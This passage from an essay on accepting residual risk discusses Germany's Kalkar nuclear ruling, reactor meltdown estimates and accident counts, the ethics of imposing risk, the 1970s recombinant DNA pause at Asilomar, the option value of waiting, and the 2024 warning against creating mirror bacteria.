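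Even the best precautions leave a residual risk. The court held that the authorities could license a reactor even if nobody could rule out future damage with absolute certainty, provided such damage appeared practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it had to be.

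*Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a flyer from the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, quotes the best-known passage. The judges wrote that requiring a law to exclude all danger to basic rights with absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and prevent the state from licensing almost any technology. Society, they wrote, had to make do with estimates based on practical reason. All citizens had to bear the inescapable uncertainties beyond "this threshold of practical reason" as "socially adequate" burdens.

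### Moral certainty written into law

Like Lemuel Shaw in the Webster trial, the German judges refused to demand absolute certainty because doing so would have made the law unworkable, and in effect they accepted moral certainty instead. The German word *Sicherheit* can obscure this, since it means both "safety" and "certainty". When the court said that no law could exclude danger with absolute *Sicherheit*, it meant both what people can know and how safe a machine can be.

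Unlike Buffon's fixed threshold, the Kalkar standard becomes stricter as the possible harm grows, but the court gave no formula for how quickly the acceptable probability should fall. If the possible harm grows from 100 deaths to 10,000, an official who wants to keep expected deaths constant would require a probability a hundred times smaller. A more cautious official might require one a thousand times smaller, and both could claim to be following the judgment.

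The phrase "practical reason" also covers two different kinds of uncertainty. The first is about accidents that engineers have studied and have good reasons to think extremely unlikely, such as the sudden rupture of a thick steel vessel. The second is about accidents that nobody has imagined. Both are inescapable in that further analysis won't eliminate them, but there is reason to believe the uncertainty is small only in the first case. Germany's Federal Administrative Court partly addressed this in a 1985 judgment on a planned reactor at Wyhl. It held that the authorities must also consider possible damage that science can neither confirm nor rule out, which helps only if someone has suspected the danger.

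An administrative court in Freiburg had applied a stricter standard in 1977, when it blocked the Wyhl reactor because the design had no shield against a burst pressure vessel. The experts considered a burst extremely unlikely, but the court gave more weight to how terrible it would be. A year later the Kalkar decision made that position much harder to defend. But if the Freiburg judges doubted whether the experts could know the probability was so low, that doubt was reasonable.

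### Who sets the threshold

Under the Kalkar decision, parliament had to decide whether the country should use nuclear energy, because that choice affected everyone's life and freedom. The executive decided how much risk to accept when licensing a particular plant, since it could adjust its requirements as knowledge improved. The judges said courts should not substitute their own assessment, because no legal criteria existed for predicting whether breeder technology would prove useful or harmful.

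The Wyhl judgment, which IPPNW's *Biblis Klagebegründung* refers to, confirmed that administrative judges may not replace the executive's view of a scientific dispute with their own. But like Gerson, they can consider how carefully officials investigated. In 1988 the same court annulled the first permit for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich because the authorities had not fully assessed the new layout after the builders moved the reactor building on account of the earthquake risk.

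In practice, then, ministers and their technical advisers set the threshold of practical reason, within limits that parliament can change. Deutscher Bundestag (1978) lists a debate on 14 December 1978 about the Kalkar reactor, together with a motion from the governing parties for a commission of inquiry. A day later Austria's parliament banned nuclear power. Austria had already finished a plant at Zwentendorf, but 50.5% of voters had rejected it in a referendum that November. The plant's owner later argued that the ban amounted to expropriation, but the court dismissed the claim (JUSLINE). West Germany and Austria had access to the same science but had reached opposite conclusions about what risk their citizens should have to bear.

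In late 2010, Germany's parliament extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years. It cancelled the extension within months of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, although experts had learned almost nothing new about the danger from German plants. The operators complained that this was irrational. The Constitutional Court replied that permitting a high-risk technology is first of all a political decision, which may depend on whether society accepts the technology (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). Parliament could therefore respond to heightened public fear of a risk that was already known.

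The court limited what fear could justify by requiring weighty public reasons for any serious interference with rights. It also found that parliament had treated two of the companies unfairly in how it set the closing dates. Still, the judgment makes clear that science does not settle how much residual risk is acceptable. Even if scientists told parliament in both 2010 and 2011 that the risk was the same, parliament could accept it in 2010 and refuse it in 2011.

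The Kalkar reactor never operated, so the court's confidence was never tested. Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the state government withheld the remaining permits, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991.

### What regulators mean by practical elimination

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards that many national regulators follow, uses a similar idea. Under its 2016 design requirements, designers have "practically eliminated" a dangerous condition if it is physically impossible, or if they can consider it "with a high level of confidence to be extremely unlikely to arise". The requirement applies to accidents that would release radioactive material on a large scale, or too early for people nearby to get away, but not to every meltdown. Designers of a new plant have to assume that the core may melt and provide a way to contain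 it.

Showing that an accident is physically impossible is the safer way to exclude it, but the conclusion depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Overheated fuel produces hydrogen, which cannot explode without oxygen. The operators of the Fukushima Daiichi plant therefore filled the steel containment vessels around their reactors with nitrogen. In 2011 hydrogen leaked from the vessels into the surrounding buildings, which contained air, and exploded.

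The second route involves two judgments. "Extremely unlikely" describes the estimated probability of the accident, and "high level of confidence" describes how far the estimate can be trusted. An engineer who calculates a chance of 1 in 10 million from a model she does not trust has met only the first requirement. The second accounts for argument failure, the possibility that the safety analysis is itself unsound. The IAEA's guidance also warns designers against relying on a calculated probability alone, but it does not specify how much confidence is enough, so here too somebody has to decide when to stop checking.

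### An estimate from 1975

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, the first thorough attempt to calculate how often reactors would melt down. A team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two water-cooled American plants in detail. Because no power plant of that kind had yet suffered a serious meltdown, the team broke each possible accident into steps that engineers had seen before, such as a broken pipe or a pump that failed to start, estimated how often each step occurred, and combined the results.

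Suppose, for example, that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that each of two emergency pumps fails on one occasion in 100. If the pumps fail independently, the chance per year that the pipe breaks and both pumps fail is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single fault disables both pumps, that fault adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. This is ten times as much as independent failures contribute. An analyst who overlooks the shared fault will report far too low a risk, even if her data about the pumps are accurate.

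Such faults did occur. In March 1975, at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some foam. The fire burned through more than a thousand cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor. The operators improvised, and the core did not melt.

Rasmussen's team concluded that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). It expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteors, and many readers took this to mean they could ignore it. Yet at the estimated rate, although a meltdown at any one plant was a remote possibility, 100 reactors would have a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year and an 18% chance of at least one in 40 years.

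Critics persuaded the commission to order a review, which a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis completed in 1978. The group praised the method and recommended wider use of it, but criticized the study's statistics, thin data and treatment of shared failures. It could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the study had "greatly understated" their uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

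Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency water supply. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Its analysis of how a reactor might fail was therefore more useful than its single estimate of how often one would, although most people remembered the estimate.

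### Counting the meltdowns

In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. That December Germany's Social Democrats proposed a law to end nuclear power, the *Kernenergieabwicklungsgesetz* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1986). They argued that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl showed that the residual risks people had considered hypothetical were real. The world's power reactors have now accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years. If WASH-1400's figure held for all of them, one would expect about one core melt in that time.

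Five reactors have suffered severe accidents. One was at Three Mile Island, one was at Chernobyl, and three were at Fukushima Daiichi, where they melted down after a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its power. Whether five is the right number to compare with the estimate depends on what one counts.

| Events in the count | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
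| Severe core melts, each reactor separately | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Severe accidents, Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| The same, plus three smaller melts | 6 | 20,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Severe accidents at American water-cooled reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The three smaller melts happened at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980 and at Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor near Detroit, in 1966. At Fermi 1, the engineers had added a metal part late in the design as a safety measure. It came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

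People who think the raw count exaggerates the danger usually point first to Chernobyl. Its design was unusual: the chain reaction could speed up as the cooling water boiled away, and it had no containment building like those at Western plants. Rasmussen's team never claimed to describe such a reactor. That is a fair reason to exclude Chernobyl when judging WASH-1400, but a weaker one when asking how often the nuclear industry is wrong about safety, since Soviet engineers had also declared their reactors safe. Almost every accident looks unusual once investigators have explained it, so excluding the unusual ones would leave almost none to count.

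The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a single cause, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about how often a disaster occurs. But counting them as one hides the fact that a plant with several reactors can lose several at once. The flood was a shared fault, like the burned cables at Browns Ferry but on a larger scale. In 2008 the plant's owner had calculated that a tsunami there might exceed 15 metres, far above the height it had prepared for, but it doubted the calculation and ordered more study.

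Reactors have also improved. Operators train on simulators, and many older plants now have extra pumps and generators, so the average accident rate over 70 years may overstate the present risk. No power reactor has suffered a severe meltdown in the more than 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima, which is consistent with a lower risk but does not prove it. Even at the earlier rate of three accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years, there would have been a 29% chance of no accident in this period.

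A count this small can't refute WASH-1400 either. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 8%. The chance of at least one among the American reactors, which were the subject of the study, would be 22%. The estimate has held up less well than the Lewis group's verdict on it, and was probably too low by a factor of about three, but it might have been right.

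In 1988 an IAEA advisory group set existing plants a target of less than one severely damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, with large releases at least ten times rarer. Chernobyl and Fukushima both caused large releases, which makes two in 20,000 reactor-years, or about ten times as many as the target allows. An error of this size is modest compared with some in the collider debate, but it matters because practical exclusion concerns rare events, and the rarer the event, the longer a mistake takes to discover. A regulator who had certified the target rate with moral certainty would have waited decades for any sign of being wrong.

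### The right to impose a small risk

Even if the estimate of 1 in 20,000 were correct, the farmer at Kalkar could still ask why an electricity company may impose that risk on his family. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by the actions of others. The right is not absolute, because then nobody could drive a car, but whoever overrides it needs a justification, and it is not enough that the risk is small. In a 2004 paper on fallacies, he criticized the argument that people who accept one risk must accept any smaller one. Living with the danger from meteors, which nobody profits from or could switch off, does not mean agreeing to an equal danger from a reactor.

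Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks. He held that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, each driver endangers the others a little, and each gains from being allowed to drive. It isn't enough that the total benefit exceeds the total harm, since the benefit could go to one group and the harm to another.

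Nuclear power meets this condition only in part. The farmer uses electricity and breathes cleaner air than he would beside a coal plant, which kills people more predictably than a reactor does. But a family in a distant city gets the same electricity with much less of the danger. A government could even this out with cheaper power, good evacuation plans and full compensation, and it could accept other risks in the farmer's region on the same terms as elsewhere. It cannot do much for people who bear some of the risk but get none of the benefits. After Chernobyl, British authorities restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh hills for 26 years.

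In 1988 Social Democratic members of parliament brought a similar complaint to the Constitutional Court. They argued that the use of plutonium left the public and future generations with a considerable danger that no public interest justified, as Wagner (1989) reports in *Verfassungswidrige Plutoniumnutzung*. Wagner, who worked at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, answered that the state also had to respect the plant operators' rights, and that the constitution did not rank life, health, property and energy supply in a fixed order but largely left it to parliament to balance them.

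Wagner is right that the operators have rights, but a company's right to run its business does not obviously include a right to endanger its neighbours. His appeal to parliament is stronger. People who disagree about a risk have to live under one policy, and a vote treats them as equals in choosing it. The farmer can campaign and vote against the reactor, and if he loses, he has still had the same say as everyone else. Supporters of this view can accept Hansson's claim that a small probability does not make a risk permissible, and argue that the vote does.

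A vote gives weaker permission if the voters have been misled. Anyone who supported reactors because of the comparison with meteors relied on a comparison that the regulator later disowned. A majority can also vote to put the danger where a minority lives, which is why the German court made parliament's choice subject to basic rights. Neither Dutch villagers near Kalkar nor people who will live beside the waste in a thousand years could vote in a German election. A democratic vote can therefore justify a good deal of domestic risk, but it covers a smaller share of the harm the further that harm spreads beyond the country or into the future.

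### What a reactor accident leaves behind

Chernobyl killed about 30 people within a few months. United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, and estimates for Europe as a whole run into the tens of thousands. The Soviet authorities moved about 350,000 people from their homes. The Fukushima accident could have been worse, and an adviser to the Japanese prime minister outlined a scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have had to leave. These harms are enormous, and some are irreversible for the people who suffer them. But even the worst scenario has a limit, because a reactor contains a known amount of radioactive material, which thins out as it spreads and decays with time.

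The survivors could also learn from what happened. After Three Mile Island, American companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers altered the remaining reactors of the same type, and after Fukushima, regulators in many countries required pumps and generators that would survive a flood. Much of engineers' confidence in reactors now comes from the lessons of accidents that their predecessors had considered practically excluded.

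The Kalkar judges relied on the possibility of correcting the decision later. They let the project continue partly because it was a prototype, which did not commit the country to using breeders on a large scale. They also said that the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider if new developments called its decision into question. A parliament can reconsider even after a very bad reactor accident. But if a technology could destroy the society that licensed it, the duty to reconsider would protect people only if someone discovered the danger before the catastrophe.

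## Recombinant DNA: pausing until more is known

The Kalkar judges let a reactor project go ahead and expected parliament to reconsider if a new danger came to light. In 1974, by contrast, a group of biologists first asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and then tried to find out whether the experiments were dangerous.

The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. A researcher would use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and let a piece of foreign DNA, such as a frog's, join the cut ends. She then put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied the foreign piece every time it divided. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, points out that the addition usually makes up less than a thousandth of the cell's DNA. But nobody knew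 whether some additions this small could make a harmless microbe dangerous.

### The Berg letter

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

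He also organized a small conference on tumour viruses at Asilomar, California, in January 1973. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes an exchange from it. Francis Black of Yale said that if five or ten people lost their lives, this might be a small price for the number of lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the work.

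Better enzymes soon made it much easier to join DNA from different species. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Berg and his ten co-signers admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the delay would mean forgoing some worthwhile experiments. No law backed the request. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

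### Matching containment to risk

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. On the last morning they agreed by a large majority that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. Four or five people voted against the full statement that followed, including Watson, who had signed the letter but now wanted to resume without such detailed restrictions.

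In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) made it their main principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted precautions to be strictest at the start and to change as knowledge improved. They still wanted some experiments to wait, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

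The British biologist Sydney Brenner persuaded the meeting to rely on biological as well as physical barriers. Researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a spill would be less dangerous. A group of scientists designed a safer virus on paper overnight.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. The lowest biological level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s. The higher levels required weaker versions of K-12, which might die in sunlight or need nutrients that are scarce in nature. Each permitted type of experiment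 required a specific combination of physical and biological containment.

The guidelines bound only institutions with federal funding. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so private companies complied voluntarily.

### A tumour virus in mice

In June 1977 experts on infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to reconsider the danger from K-12. Talbot reports a consensus that it was harmless and that added DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In a letter to NIH, the chairman claimed only that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. That left open whether it might make a laboratory worker ill or pass dangerous genes to hardier bacteria.

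Some evidence on the second point already existed. Two British bacteriologists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, had studied what happened to K-12 after people swallowed it. They presented their results at Asilomar as evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

NIH also sponsored a direct test of the fear that had stopped Berg. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in rodents. If bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could start an infection, it ought to show up in mice. Time's *Doomsday* described plans to run such "worst case" experiments in a P4 laboratory, a white trailer behind barbed wire.

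The researchers first needed to know what the viral DNA would do on its own. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less effective than whole virus at infecting mice. Injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was still enough to infect them. But mice that ate microgram doses, at least about a thousand times larger, did not become infected.

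In related experiments, the team put the polyoma DNA into plasmids in weakened *E. coli*, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. None of the mice became infected. The team also tried phages, viruses that infect bacteria, as carriers. Some mice became infected when injected with phages containing two linked copies of the polyoma DNA, though the phages were far less effective at causing infection than polyoma itself.

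NIH considered the results reassuring. Two critics, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon, argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the experiments had revealed a new route of infection. They had a point, but a laboratory worker would still have been much safer handling the recombinant phages than the natural virus. A more serious limitation is that the experiments tested only whether a virus could escape from a bacterium, not what would happen if the bacterium itself made something harmful, such as a toxin.

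NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting others. Israel and colleagues published their results three months later, although officials may have seen them earlier. So the first relaxation probably depended more on the experts' judgment of K-12 than on the mouse experiments. Susan Wright's history *Molecular Politics* has a chapter on this reassessment called "Defusing the Controversy", and scientists who wanted to get back to work had reason to welcome good news.

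The evidence was good enough to relax the rules for ordinary genes in K-12, but not to show that recombinant DNA was safe in general. NIH mostly respected this difference, since it revised the rules in small steps, about every three months, and could have tightened them again. By 1983, Talbot writes, researchers had made millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any actual hazard. This is strong evidence that the experiments they performed were safe, but much weaker evidence that the ones the rules had prevented would have been.

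### The value of waiting

In 1974, the year of the Berg letter, economists explained why a pause can be worthwhile even when going ahead looks beneficial. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wild area, a choice that can be postponed but not undone. They showed that when people expect to learn more about the benefits, this irreversibility is a reason not to develop now, even for someone who does not mind risk. Claude Henry similarly showed that year that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average, and then chooses the best plan, will make irreversible decisions too often.

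Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose that a new technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 300. Deploying it now has an expected value of

10 + 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 20 − 15 = 5.

This is better than never deploying it, which is worth zero. But suppose that one period of research would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous. The board could then wait, and deploy in the second period only if it is safe:

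0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

Waiting is better than deploying immediately by 4.5, because it avoids an expected loss of 15 while giving up 10 in the first period and an expected 0.5 in the second. A calculation that compares only "deploy" with "reject" leaves out the option of waiting.

Whether the board should wait depends on the probability of harm, *p*. Deploying now is worth 20 − 300*p* and waiting is worth 10(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 1/29, or about 3.4%, and below that deploying now is better. Deploying now is better than rejecting the technology whenever *p* is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. Between 3.4% and 6.7%, then, the board should wait even though deploying now has a positive expected value. The worse the possible catastrophe, the surer the board must be of safety before it deploys without waiting. With a possible loss of 3 million instead of 300, waiting would be better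 at any probability above about 1 in 300,000.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Waiting was the better choice in this example because it yielded information, the harm was irreversible, and the delay lost only one period's benefit. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

| Change to the example | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9.5 |
| Research reveals nothing | 5 | 0 |
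| Research misses half of dangerous technologies | 5 | 2.25 |
| Harm is reversible: the board can withdraw after one period and repair the damage for 30 | 18 | 9.5 |
| Delay brings its own 2% chance of losing 300 | 5 | 3.5 |

If research reveals nothing, the board faces the same 5% risk in the second period with only one period of benefit left. Deploying would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the board would reject the technology and get zero. If research never mislabels a safe technology as dangerous, it must detect at least 69% of dangerous ones for waiting to be worthwhile. A board that announces a pause should therefore be able to say what it will study and which results would change its mind.

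When the harm is reversible, deployment is a good way to learn. It has a 95% chance of gaining 20 and a 5% chance of gaining 10 and then losing 30, so its expected value is 19 − 1 = 18. The last row could describe a vaccine that might stop an epidemic. Waiting leaves the option of using the vaccine later, but people it could have saved may die in the meantime. This is also a problem for versions of the precautionary principle that treat delay as automatically safe.

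The biologists' pause met these conditions fairly well. Bacteria multiply, so nobody could have recalled a dangerous strain that survived outside the laboratory. The delay did little harm because the technique had no practical uses yet, whereas a ten-year halt would have postponed the production of human insulin by bacteria. No competitor took advantage of the pause, but such restraint is harder to arrange among companies, including those now developing AI.

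The information condition was harder to meet. In the seven months between the letter and the conference, scientists had time to design safeguards but gathered little evidence about the hazards. As Fredrickson notes, getting that evidence would have required the forbidden experiments. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the Asilomar statement, later asked how anyone could discover the truth "without taking a minimum of risk".

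The guidelines let a researcher put a possibly dangerous gene into a weakened bacterium inside a P4 laboratory, where an accident would probably do little harm, and use the results to decide what to allow elsewhere. The researcher takes a small risk to learn about a larger one, which isn't quite the choice in Arrow and Fisher's model. This approach works only if the experiment is safely contained and resembles the wider use closely enough for its results to apply.

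### Who decided, and what they left out

At Asilomar the scientists were judging their own work. Berg chose the final list of guests. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public should take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, so some of those deciding the rules worked for institutions that stood to profit.

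Anderson complained instead about the participants' inexperience. When he asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, they admitted that they had too little experience. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Yet he voted for the final statement, because he had not had time to consider all the issues. The organizers had set a deadline of noon, so the vote count is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

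The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticized the selection of participants and the limits on what they could discuss. The organizers concentrated on accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Precautions such as weakened bacteria and airtight cabinets do not protect against someone who wants an organism to spread. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the conference alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. The treaty had no system of inspection, so the fact that diplomats were already dealing with weapons was a weak reason to leave them out of the discussion. The Soviet Union, whose delegates endorsed the Asilomar consensus, was secretly building an enormous weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

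The organizers' defenders can answer that these scientists raised the alarm themselves, which did some harm to their careers, and that a meeting covering every issue might not have reached any agreement. Krimsky conceded that inviting more groups risked losing control of the issues. Fredrickson, who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, warned against judging the conference by hindsight, whether by the absence of any disaster since then or by the enormous benefits of the research. His warning is fair and applies to Asilomar's admirers as well as its critics.

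The fear that the public would stop the research was exaggerated. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that researchers had feared a public debate would lead to "crippling restrictions". In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of local people, including a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions. NIH also added members from outside science to its advisory committee.

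Historians returned to these questions in 2025, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, describes Asilomar as a "near-mythic" precedent whose real legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, rather than its rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, examines local rules around Boston and concludes that they helped the biotechnology industry operate there. If Scheffler is right, the scientists could have shared the decision with the public much earlier without losing their research.

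About 300 people met at Asilomar that February to reconsider the legacy of the first meeting. They discussed biological weapons, as well as organisms that scientists intend to release into the environment. Laboratory containment can protect people from these organisms only until their release.

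## Mirror life and the precautionary principle

In December 2024, when a group of scientists called for mirror organisms not to be created, nobody yet knew how to build one. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974, by contrast, could already do the experiments that worried them.

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical cells made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Evolution works in small steps and could not flip all of a cell's molecules at once, so a mirror organism could come only from a laboratory.

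On its own, a mirror bacterium would work as well as the ordinary bacterium it copied. The danger comes from how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and they might not recognise reversed ones. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to control mirror bacteria for the same reason.

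Some scientists used to think mirror life would be safe because it would not interact with other organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis were enthusiastic about it in their book *Regenesis*, expecting that industry could use it without fear of infection or contamination. Church later signed the warning against creating it.

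### The warning and how sure its authors were

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a warning published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) wrote that most of them had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. Some had hoped for years to create such bacteria.

The researchers who assessed the risks of mirror bacteria were more confident about some steps of their argument than others. They thought the bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants. Experiments support part of this, since mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The researchers said only that they could not rule out the worst case, in which a mirror bacterium spreads through many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability.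 But they said even a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species could do unprecedented and irreversible harm.

At Asilomar, biologists had relied heavily on bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Adamala and colleagues did not think this would be enough for mirror bacteria. A weakened mirror bacterium might escape its limits through evolution or human error, and once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily. New antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, also concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures would make the risk acceptable.

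The expected benefits were modest by comparison. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria.

Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". They asked funders not to support work with that goal, and wanted to stop anyone from producing certain advanced precursors of a mirror cell. They proposed no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. They estimated that nobody would be able to build a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, which left time for discussion. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health.

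### The response through 2026

Scientific bodies took up the warning faster than governments did. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, and scientists met in Paris and Manchester that year to discuss the subject. In July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, that governments had not yet set out policy responses.

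Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a proposal by another RAND team. The team argued that prevention has to come before anyone creates the first mirror organism, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They wanted the United States to work with China and other scientific powers, since an agreement among allies alone might start the competition it was meant to prevent.

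Not everyone accepts the worst case. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British government advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium hide from the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* adds that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. Adamala and colleagues had considered this shortage and thought that freedom from predators might make up for it. They also argued that a bacterium might not need special equipment to infect a host whose defences hardly responded. Both sides' arguments are reasonable, and nobody can settle them by observation because no mirror cells exist.

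There is also disagreement about how far the restrictions should reach. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in September 2025 against stopping research on mirror molecules. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that the discussion has so far focused on the dangers, and points to the opportunities too. But some work on useful molecules also brings a mirror cell closer. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* finds no established way to decide which research to restrict and which only to monitor.

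*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the American government's biosecurity advisory board, offers an explanation for such disagreements. In their experience, informed people of goodwill often disagree about dangerous research because weighing risks against benefits involves values as well as facts. Before any such experiment, they would ask, among other things, whether it addresses a problem that people must solve to protect humanity from a significant threat. Nobody has yet named a problem of that kind that only mirror bacteria could solve.

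### The parts of a precautionary principle

The recommendation on mirror life is an example of precaution, but the precautionary principle is a family of principles that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that every version specifies a level of harm, a level of evidence and a response. If an activity might cause that level of harm and the evidence is at least that strong, the response should follow.

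| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible adverse effects | People do not fully understand the effects | Do not proceed |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
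| Adamala and colleagues | Unprecedented and irreversible harm | Harm is plausible, with no compelling evidence of safety | Do not create mirror organisms |

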